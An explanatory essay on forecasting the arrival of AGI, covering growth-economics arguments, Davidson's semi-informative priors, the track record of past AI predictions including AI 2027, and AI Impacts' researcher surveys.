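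Advanced AI could restore the old feedback, because an economy can build more machines much as it once raised more people. Suppose capital accounts for 40% of production and labor for the rest. With a fixed workforce, doubling the machines raises output by only about a third (2^0.4 is 1.32). If machines can also do the workers' jobs, doubling the machines doubles output, and better technology adds to that. This result depends heavily on AI being able to do nearly every job, because if people still have to do a few essential tasks, the supply of people limits how fast the rest of the economy can grow.

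The report was part of Open Philanthropy's effort to estimate how far away transformative AI is. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra had defined transformative AI in that work as AI that makes the world economy grow by 20–30% a year, roughly ten times its current rate. Davidson concluded, in a passage that Karnofsky quotes, that economics provides no good reason to dismiss the possibility of such AI this century, which is a much weaker claim than a forecast. He describes what could happen to growth once AI can replace labor, and he estimated the date separately, based on the effort spent on AI research.

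Davidson's explanation also makes it hard to use Roodman's date of 2047 as a forecast for AI. If the feedback between output and population broke down in the 19th century, Roodman's curve describes a process that no longer operates. Advanced AI might restart it, but then a forecaster would need to know when AI will arrive before she could use the curve. The long record is more useful as evidence that growth rates can change enormously, since they have done so before. That weakens the objection that 30% growth is too strange to consider.

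### Decades between invention and productivity

In Roodman's equation, new ideas raise output everywhere as soon as someone has them, but in real economies this takes much longer. Maas lists two kinds of delay, unexpected obstacles to inventing something and the time an invention takes to spread. Obstacles to invention postpone the date when advanced AI exists, while slow spread postpones only its effects on the economy.

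Electricity is the usual example of a technology that spread slowly. The first public power stations in London and New York opened in 1882, but productivity in American manufacturing didn't surge until the 1920s. Many factory owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor that drove the same shafts and belts. The larger gains came after they gave each machine its own small motor, which let them arrange the machines in the order of the work and build lighter, single-story factories. These changes required new buildings and managers who knew how to use them.

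Steam and computers followed a similar course. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but steam contributed little to British productivity growth before about 1830. In 1987, sixteen years after the first commercial microprocessor, Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s. Three cases make a small reference class, and people remember them partly because the delays were so long, but they show that a useful invention can be in use for decades before it measurably raises national productivity.

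Forecasters who expect AI to repeat this pattern point out that companies still have to reorganize work, retrain staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Those who expect a faster change cite cloud delivery and AI's ability to help with its own rollout. Quick delivery alone is not enough, since software was also easy to copy and the gains from computers still took decades. The argument about rollout is stronger, because AI that matched people at most cognitive work could help redesign workplaces, which earlier machines could not do. The dispute therefore depends partly on what kind of AI a forecaster has in mind. A system that helps with some tasks will probably need the same slow adjustments as electricity did, while one that can take over an entire remote job needs far fewer.

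AI research is a special case because long delays in adopting AI across the rest of the economy would not directly hold it back. A handful of companies could use AI to build better AI without waiting for hospitals, banks or schools to adopt it, though they would still need chips and power plants, which take years to build.

Roodman notes that delays also rule out infinite output. If this year's growth depends on the size of the economy 20 years ago, it depends on a finite number and must be finite. Delays would slow growth long before the point at which the simple equation predicts infinite output. In the example that starts from 3% growth, the fourth doubling takes only six years, while electrification took decades to raise productivity. Output could still become enormous, but later than the equation implies.

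Ordinary growth figures are also weak evidence about how close AI companies are to AGI, because a company could build AGI decades before productivity rises.

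## What does the effort spent so far imply?

A forecaster can also look at AI research itself instead of the economy. The field of AI began at a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956. Building human-level AI has been one of its central aims ever since, and nobody has done it yet. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) works out what someone could conclude from little more than that. He imagines a person who has been isolated since 1956, except for yearly updates on the number of AI researchers, the computation they used and whether AGI exists. This person knows that ambitious research often takes decades, but knows nothing about any AI system.

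Davidson defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He focuses on the chance that it arrives by 2036 because Karnofsky said in 2016 that transformative AI had a more than 10% chance of arriving within 20 years.

### Laplace's rule

Davidson starts from a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to find the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow, if all you know is that it has risen on each of the past n days. Laplace treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and started by assuming that every value of that chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely. The probability of a sunrise tomorrow is then (n + 1)/(n + 2). This is the fraction of days with a sunrise after you add two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

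For AGI, each year of research counts as a trial, and every trial so far has failed. After n failed years, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2), which was 1/66 after the 64 years from 1956 to 2020. The chance of failing for another 16 years is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81. Almost everything cancels, leaving 65/81, or 80%, so the rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

This is too high, because the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten. Ambitious projects rarely succeed that fast. Years of failure reduce the excess optimism but don't remove it. The early figures also depend on how long a trial lasts, which shouldn't matter. The chance of AGI in the first ten years is 99% with one-month trials and 83% with two-year trials.

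People make a similar mistake when they assume that something will last about as long again as it already has. Davidson gives the example of a building that has stood for a month. Nobody expects it to come down in another month, because most buildings last much longer.

### A lower starting chance

Davidson keeps the trials but lets the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first one, the *first-trial probability*. If she sets it at 1/N, then after n failures the chance of success on the next trial is

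1/(N + n)

and the chance of success within the next m trials is

m/(N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. For any N, the chance of success within the first N − 1 trials is 50%, so someone who chose N = 300 in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of taking more than 299 years.

Davidson's central choice is 300. After 64 years without success by 2020, the chance of AGI in the 16 years to 2036 is 16/(300 + 64 + 16 − 1) = 16/379, or about 4%.

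By 2026 there had been six more failures. They lower the chance of success in the next year from 1/364 to 1/370, and the chance over the next 16 years from 4.22% to 4.16%. The chance of AGI by 2036 falls further, to 10/379 or 2.6%, almost entirely because only ten years are left instead of 16.

| First-trial probability | 2020 to 2036 (16 years) | 2026 to 2042 (16 years) | 2026 to 2036 (10 years) |
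|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 19.8% | 18.4% | 12.3% |
| 1/50 | 12.4% | 11.9% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 8.6% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.9% |

Failure has so little effect because someone who starts at 1/300 already expects to fail for a long time. Davidson compares this to landing in an unfamiliar country and having ten dry days. If you had guessed that it rained there every other day, your estimate of the chance of rain tomorrow falls from 1/2 to 1/12. If you had guessed one day in 50, it falls only from 1/50 to 1/60.

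That weakens a common argument against early dates, that people have tried for decades without success. To get a figure well below 4%, a forecaster has to choose a larger N, so most of her doubt must come from believing that AGI already looked many centuries away in 1956. The failures are stronger evidence against very optimistic forecasts, because this calculation can't give more than about 20% by 2036, however easy AGI seemed in 1956.

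The formulas assume a particular level of confidence in the starting estimate. A forecaster with less confidence should give each failure more weight, and Davidson thinks up to twice as much is reasonable. Doubling the weight lowers the central answer from 4.2% to 3.6%.

### Where the 300 comes from

Since the answer depends mostly on N, Davidson looks for evidence about it in four reference classes. He finds the most informative class to be technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build and that experts consider feasible. The 11 successes he lists took a median of 75 years, but the list leaves out fields that failed. His cautious estimate is therefore a 25% chance of success within 100 years, which makes N about 300. A more optimistic estimate, 50% within 50 years, makes N about 50. He would give a serious field at least a 3% chance of reaching a central goal within a century,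 which limits N to at most about 3,000.

Two other reference classes limit how high the first-trial probability can reasonably be. The first is technologies that transform work and society. AGI would be one of these, so its chance of arriving in a given year can't exceed the chance that some technology of this kind arrives. Davidson counts only two past transformations, adjusts for the speed of technological progress and gets a limit of 1/130. The second class is transformative technologies that scientists are trying to build, and he estimates that there were about ten in 2020. If each had a high chance of success, the method would predict several revolutions a decade. Davidson expected fewer than 0.5 successes among the ten in ten years, which suggests a limit of 1/100.

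The last class is mathematical conjectures. The research group AI Impacts found that an unsolved conjecture has roughly a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year of research. This class has the best data of the four, but it probably resembles building AGI the least.

Davidson settles on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, which gives a 1.5% to 9% chance by 2036. He calls all four arguments weak and says a reasonable person could choose numbers at least three times higher or lower.

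### Counting researchers and computation

A calendar year counts as one trial whether ten people or ten thousand worked on AI that year. Davidson therefore also tries defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total *researcher-years* so far (one researcher-year is a year's work by one person). He uses percentages because he doesn't know even roughly how much effort AGI will take, and because each advance tends to take more research than the last.

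He assumes that 1/300 a year would suit a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average growth of the American research workforce from 1930 to 2014. AI grew faster, with the number of peer-reviewed papers rising by about 11% a year over two decades, so each calendar year counts as roughly two and a half years of typical growth. The 64 failures become about 160, and the 16 years to 2036 become about 40 trials. The formula then gives 40/(300 + 160 + 40 − 1), or 8%. The adjustment raises the forecast because the additional future trials outweigh the additional failures.

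The third definition of a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to train one AI system. In 2020 the largest amount was about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which OpenAI used to train its language model GPT-3 at a cost of about $4.6 million. To compare computation with research, Davidson uses a result from image recognition, where better algorithms cut the computation needed for the same performance 44-fold in seven years. That requirement halved about five and a half times while total researcher-years roughly doubled, so he treats one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computation.

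Davidson expected computation to become 100 times cheaper by 2036. If the largest training run then cost $100 million, the computation used in the largest run would have doubled about 11 times since GPT-3, and the chance of AGI would be 7%. If it cost $100 billion, there would be about 21 doublings and a 13% chance, so spending a thousand times more would less than double the probability. His central figure for this definition is higher, at 15%, because he also uses estimates of the computation in brains and in evolution. Some of these imply that serious attempts began only recently, so there are few failures to count.

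### The combined forecast and the growth in spending

Davidson gives each of the three definitions an initial weight of 30% and puts the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. He then adjusts the weights because no one had built AGI by 2020. If one definition implied a 50% chance of no AGI by then and another implied 25%, the first definition's weight doubles relative to the second's.

The result is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a low estimate of 1% and a high one of 18%. Karnofsky gives the later central estimates as 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100, so the median falls after 2100. The forecast rises slowly after 2036 partly because Davidson assumed that effort would grow more slowly, with growth in the number of researchers dropping from 11% a year to 4% and spending on the largest training run staying at $1 billion. Epoch AI reviewed several timeline models and found Davidson's the most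 convincing of those that take an outside view.

Recent growth in spending is most relevant to the $1 billion assumption. Between 2012 and 2018, spending on the largest runs rose more than tenfold every two years. If it rose tenfold every two years from GPT-3's $4.6 million, a single run would cost $1 billion by about 2025, more than ten years earlier than on Davidson's central path. Replacing $1 billion with $100 billion by 2036 would add very roughly two percentage points to the 8% forecast. The increase is modest because the computation-based versions have less than a third of the weight.

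Money that companies have already spent lowers the forecast, because each increase in spending that didn't produce AGI counts as another failure. Davidson calculated that his 8% would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025. A forecaster using his method in 2026 should start near 4.6% and raise it if she expects training budgets to grow faster than Davidson assumed.

### Objections to the method

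Davidson's reviewers suggested other reference classes, some of which would probably give much lower odds. One was very hard ancient ambitions, such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold. Another was the time from a technology's conception to its completion, as with flight from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. Davidson isn't sure what numbers these would give. He admits that choosing classes is highly subjective but argues that several weak comparisons can still narrow the range. He also provides a tool for readers to enter their own values.

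A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, the forum post that announced the work, pointed out that the same prior should cover other technologies in these classes, such as mind reading. Davidson's limit based on ten transformative technologies is meant to deal with this problem, though he puts very little trust in its exact value. He has a better answer for cases like the philosopher's stone, whose first-trial probability should be far lower than AGI's because no serious scientific field is trying to make one, people failed for centuries, and it may well be impossible.

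Another commenter, on the LessWrong version of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a visual guide to the method, called the prior useless. The commenter doubted that a "first trial" is a clear-cut thing with a sensible probability, or that it could be related to the success of all later trials. Davidson agrees that AI research isn't really a series of independent attempts, and that AGI could not have arrived in 1957, so he tested versions in which researchers must complete several separate tasks, sometimes in a fixed order. With the same chance of success in the first 100 years, these versions gave much lower odds than the simple one early on, but were within a factor of two of it after about 50 years. This is a good answer to the complaint about the model's structure, but not to the objection that nobody in 1956 could have given sensible odds even for the first century.

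The choice of start date usually has a small effect on the forecast. With N = 300, moving it from 1956 to 2000, when a computer comparable to the brain first cost about $1 billion, raises the probability by 2036 from 4.2% to 4.8%. Someone could argue that people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, and almost 7,000 years of failure would reduce the probability to 0.2%. Davidson replies that an ancient year should count for less than a modern one because technology advanced so slowly. When he weights the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, everything before 1956 amounts to between 139 and 220 modern years, and the probability is about 3%. The start date has more effect when the first-trial probability is high and the trials are researcher-years, in which case moving it to 2000 raises the high estimate from 15% to 25%.

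The method's most serious limitation is that it leaves out how close current systems are to AGI. Davidson did this deliberately, because he wanted a starting point that people could adjust with other evidence. He accepts that some people will consider the omitted evidence the most important. In 2021 he thought the omission made his near-term odds too high, since AI systems were plainly far from running a company or doing scientific research. He corrects for this by treating future years in which AGI seems ruled out as failures that have already happened, which is how he got the 4.6%.

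Knowing what remains to be done can change the forecast a lot. Suppose a forecaster knew in 2020 that AGI still needed three independent breakthroughs, each of which researchers had sought since 1956. Even if each had a 20% chance of arriving by 2036, the generous figure from Laplace's rule, the chance of all three would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If she instead had good evidence that only one easy step remained, Davidson's 8% would be far too low. The isolated person Davidson imagines would give the same forecast in both cases. His figures are therefore most useful to people who distrust every measure of how far AI has come, and anyone with a reliable measure should soon move away from them.

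### The argument from rising investment

A simpler argument, which needs no formula, is that modest investment has already produced impressive AI, so much larger investment may produce a great deal more. Karnofsky reads Davidson's work in roughly this way, and adds that AI models only recently came close to insect brains in size. GPT-3 cost less than $5 million to train. If research effort has grown by 11% a year, it has doubled about every six and a half years, and around half of all AI research ever done took place in the last six or seven. The phrase "seventy years of failure" therefore overstates how much effort has gone into AI.

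The argument gives no date, and progress doesn't rise in proportion to spending. If each doubling of total effort brings a similar advance, as Davidson assumes, the next advance takes as much effort as all the work before it. Progress would slow once investment stopped growing exponentially, even if spending stayed at a record level. Rising investment also partly reflects what investors expect, which is why Sarma and colleagues treat it as a signal, so it is not fully independent of other forecasts.

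The argument also depends on what AI systems have achieved, which the isolated person Davidson imagines would not know. Someone who thinks those achievements have little to do with general intelligence can accept all the spending figures and still see no reason to expect AGI soon.

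## How accurate have earlier forecasts been?

People have been making predictions about AI for seventy years, and some of the predicted dates have passed. A forecaster can use this record to correct her own dates only if the old forecasts are specific enough to check and there are enough of them to show a pattern.

### Published dates for human-level AI

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) looked for such a pattern in 257 predictions that two researchers had collected from the literature since 1950. Only 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year. He used the year with a 50% chance if the predictor gave one, the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, and his own judgment for phrases such as "within thirty years".

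The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common even among experts. Most often, the date was 16 to 25 years after the prediction, as in 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 others (39%). The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. These results gave some support to the old joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. One explanation is that a date about twenty years away makes a researcher's work sound relevant but can't turn out wrong during her current career.

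Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that experts predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these put AI within five years of the predictor's expected death, so they rejected the theory.

The cluster at 16 to 25 years is modest, since more than 60% of the predictions in each group fell outside it. The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake, as Armstrong and Sotala agree. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that their public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column about how each person reached the prediction, in which 62 entries were marked "expert authority". An expert who offered a model or an argument instead of a bare opinion therefore counted as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil and at least four others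 appeared in both groups.

Armstrong then counted the predictions again by profession. Among researchers working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers, 47% among futurists and 13% among everyone else. Half of the last group's predictions were for more than 75 years ahead. The groups seem to differ, though Armstrong calls the data incredibly sparse. The difference also doesn't show that AGI researchers know more, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it.

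Published predictions may not represent what most researchers believed, either. The best-known public predictions from before 1980 gave dates that were too early. But Donald Michie's 1970s survey covered about ten times as many people as those predictions did, and it suggests that most computer scientists did not expect human-level AI by 2014. Armstrong and Sotala's dataset seems to count the whole survey as one prediction.

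Predictions from different decades look much alike, apart from very old ones. AI Impacts treats this as weak evidence that forecasters hardly respond to new facts. Armstrong and Sotala expected the forecasts to be poor before they looked at the data, because experts tend to do well at repeated tasks with quick feedback, and nobody gets feedback on a date for AGI. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh later studied five famous claims about AI, including the proposal for the Dartmouth conference. They found that experts were generally overconfident and that models did better than expert judgment.

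The record of AGI dates is also one-sided. Until someone builds human-level AI, a prediction of its date can only fail by being too early. A 1970 prediction that it would arrive in 2200 can't be shown to be wrong yet. All 15 failed predictions in the dataset were therefore too early, and they would be even if forecasters as a whole had set their dates too late. So the number of failures gives a forecaster no good reason to move her own date later.

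In 2026, Sarma and colleagues still listed the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Forecasters have partly dealt with this by asking narrower questions that resolve within a year or two.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

The publication AI Digest asked 421 forecasters a set of narrower questions, recruiting them mostly through X and its newsletter. They were an unusual group, since half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes.

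| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing problems in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: tasks from hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
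| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were mostly accurate, but some of the starting values were out of date. OpenAI's o3 model had raised the top score to about 72% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath, and the organizers added these figures several weeks after the survey opened. Forecasters who saw them had much less progress left to predict. On Cybench, some forecasts were too low because forecasters thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores.

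The forecasts were least accurate on revenue. Many forecasters expected it to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. The starting figure for OpenAI was four months old, but even tripling the correct combined total for the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion, gives only $19.2 billion. By contrast, forecasters greatly overestimated how much public concern about technology would rise.

Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would go from medium to high, and it did. Nobody could score the question about persuasion, because OpenAI removed that category from its framework during the year.

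### Forecasters who were too slow

The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel includes AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares the panel's forecasts and his own with events up to October 2026. He joined the panel in August 2025 and was more optimistic about AI's abilities than most of its members.

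For LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, Todd forecast a top score of 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast of the experts, the superforecasters and the public. By his account, AI had already reached 53% at the end of 2025. On FrontierMath he forecast 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but the top score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest's forecasters had made more accurate predictions for FrontierMath, with an earlier deadline.

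Most panelists also underestimated the *time horizon* measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a given success rate. They expected the horizon at 80% success to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

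The most surprising result was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI appears to have solved one of these with AI in September 2026, though nobody has formally validated the result yet. Todd had given only a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict such progress. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

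Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may also turn out too high. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

These misses are weaker evidence of a general bias than their number suggests, because many probably have the same cause. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Todd often chose a number halfway between the new trend and the old one, and then the new trend continued. If progress had returned to its earlier rate, the same reasoning would have made his forecasts too high. He also misjudged how scores grow. If a score doubles at a steady rate, a rise from 2% to 4% takes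 as long as one from 10% to 20%, so rapid progress can be easy to miss while scores are low.

### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project wrote its forecast *AI 2027* as a month-by-month story with numerical predictions. In the story, the leading company fully automates its coding in early 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of that year. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the first part of the story with what happened. It gives each quantity a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast as predicted. The combined pace was about 0.65.

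That number depends on how the group averaged. Weighting the 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 0.75, but seven of them concerned computing power. The group averaged within each category first to keep that topic from dominating.

The individual results varied. In the scenario, the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best real model reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as a central projection from the group's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve the group had published, which contained an error. Readers in 2025 saw the published curve, so 0.66 is the fairer measure of the forecast they were given.

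The group judged most of the story's descriptions to be on pace as well, although it admits that some were already true when published. The scenario wrongly put rival companies three to nine months behind the leader, when the gap between the top American companies was more like zero to two months. Some descriptions are too vague to grade. One reader pointed out that the group had predicted "frequently" updated models without saying how often.

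The scenario, published in April 2025, placed full coding automation about 21 months later. At 65% of that pace, the same progress would take about 32 months, which moves coding automation to late 2027 and superintelligence to mid-2029. The group also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in later years, so it pushed the dates back further, to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

A pace below 1 doesn't mean that the group's probabilities were wrong. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 was their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. They therefore thought that events would more likely than not unfold more slowly than in their story.

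By August 2026 the pace looked faster. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's. Revenue was well ahead of the scenario. According to Todd, the scenario's leading company earned $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance. If METR is right, the group greatly underestimated the speed-up, though many people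 had considered its forecasts too optimistic.

METR's estimate is very uncertain, though. Its researchers would not be surprised by any speed-up from 1.3x to 3x, and at 1.3x the group's August forecast would not have failed. Four of them spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Outsiders can't check the estimate, and it covers only one of the many quantities in the scenario.

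Other company data suggest that the scenario was too fast. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI has measured how long a task its systems can complete in its own research work. From June to October 2026, the length of tasks they could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than either *AI 2027* or projections of METR's chart implied. Naam argues that benchmarks favor tidy tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, while real work is messier. He used little or no Anthropic data, because Anthropic has not released comparable detail. The two findings could both be correct, since they concern different companies and measure different things.

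*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) reviews Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. Another four are still open or too early to grade.

### From benchmark scores to AGI dates

In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. A year of results therefore did little to show whose HLMI dates were better. If forecasters underestimated benchmark scores, they may also be expecting AGI too late, but the survey results are a reason to be careful with that inference.

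People can also agree about future benchmark scores and disagree about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median for AGI was then around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. A crucial difference between them is how strongly they think benchmark progress indicates progress toward AGI. RE-Bench, for instance, has clean tasks with quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. A system could score well on RE-Bench and still be unable to automate AI research.

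Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between "grind" and "insight." People are fairly good at predicting grind, which is progress that comes from hard work and money. Even release dates for video games, though often too optimistic, are rarely absurd. Insight is much harder to predict because nobody knows when someone will have the idea that solves a problem. Raising the score on a benchmark that companies are already working on looks mostly like grind. The recent misses are a good reason to expect AGI earlier if it needs only more grind, but they are much weaker evidence about its date if it needs new ideas.

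How far ahead a forecast looks also matters. Todd found that events AI company leaders expected within six months usually took between six and 18 months, or one to three times as long. Applying the same factor to Hassabis's forecast of AGI in two to three years gives a range of two to nine years, but 18 months of results can't show whether the factor holds over so long a period.

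## What do experts, forecasters and markets expect?

Most groups of researchers and forecasters expect AGI later than Hassabis, a single company leader, but their dates differ by almost two decades. AI researchers surveyed in late 2024 gave 2042 for machines that can do every task. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave 2050 for AGI, while users of the forecasting platform Metaculus gave 2032. Much of the spread comes from how the questions were worded and who chose to answer them.

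### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at five leading conferences or in one journal. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" so that people with strong views on AI risk would have no special reason to take part. AI Impacts also paid respondents, to attract people who didn't care much about the subject. About 15%, or 2,778 people, took part. From their answers, Grace and colleagues calculated a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For the full automation of labor, the corresponding dates were 2037 and 2116.

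AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, a rate of 10%. Removing people who had been invited by mistake left 1,580 respondents. Their combined answers put a 50% chance on HLMI by 2042 and on full automation by 2098.

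| Year of survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Surveyed researchers thought high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024. Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. But AI Impacts also began recruiting from six publication venues instead of two in 2023, so a different mix of respondents may explain some of the change. Asking the same people again avoids this problem. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that did this with some of the 2016 respondents. The group's median moved later, from 2062 to 2076, but the group was so small that the change could easily be due to chance.

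AI Impacts published the 2042 date 21 months after respondents gave their answers, and they had seen none of the progress of 2025 and 2026. A newer poll gives much earlier dates. In October 2026 Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% said it already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% within three to five. That puts the median between two and five years away. However, this definition is much easier to meet than that of HLMI, and 103 people are too few to show how far opinion in the field has moved.

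### How wording changes the date

AI Impacts asks about each milestone in two ways. For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), half the respondents give the years by which they think it has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half give the chance that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts assigns respondents to the two groups at random, so the groups' forecasts would agree if people had fixed beliefs about HLMI.

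Experts' forecasts vary with how the question is asked. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the raw answers from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. When respondents were asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would reach a 50% chance of arriving, the median answer was in 20 years. When they were asked how likely HLMI was within a given number of years, the median was 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years. The first question therefore puts the 50% date around 2043, and the second around 2063. The published date of 2047 combines both versions, and there is no good evidence about which is more accurate.

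The gap between HLMI and full automation is larger still. Respondents in 2024 put full automation 56 years after HLMI, down from 69 the year before. Jobs are made of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job, and AI Impacts can't fully explain why respondents expect such a long delay. Perhaps people who think about whole occupations remember parts of the work that they overlook when they think about tasks.

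News reports have quoted the HLMI date far more often than the later one. Adamczewski thinks this gives a selective picture, so he combines the answers to both questions. His forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He also uses the median respondent's probability for each year instead of the average, although he has very little confidence that this is an improvement.

That choice matters because opinion on full automation is polarized. For 2080 and 2100, many respondents put the probability near zero and many others put it near 100%. If half a group is sure something will happen by 2100 and the other half is sure it won't, the average probability is 50%, which nobody in the group believes. Even in Adamczewski's combined data, a quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance by 2048 and another quarter gave more than 60%. Reporting only "2047" hides how much the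 researchers disagree.

Fitting a curve to each respondent's three answers causes smaller errors, because the gamma distribution can match only two of the three points exactly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the chance on the fitted curve was 99.98%. Errors like this barely affect the combined date.

### Who answers the surveys

A 10% or 15% response rate is normal for a survey this large, but the results could be biased if the people who didn't respond would have answered differently. AI Impacts found that people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 16% less likely than average to respond, and those who did expected HLMI earlier, so full participation would probably have moved the date slightly earlier. Most of AI Impacts' other checks concern its questions about human extinction, so they provide less reassurance about the dates.

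Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because these companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to survey. Including more of them would probably make the forecast date earlier, since they seem to expect faster change. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which is based on interviews with 25 researchers in 2025, academics were more skeptical about explosive growth than people at the companies. Company staff are worth listening to because they have seen unreleased systems, but they also chose to work there and often own shares, which could bias their forecasts.

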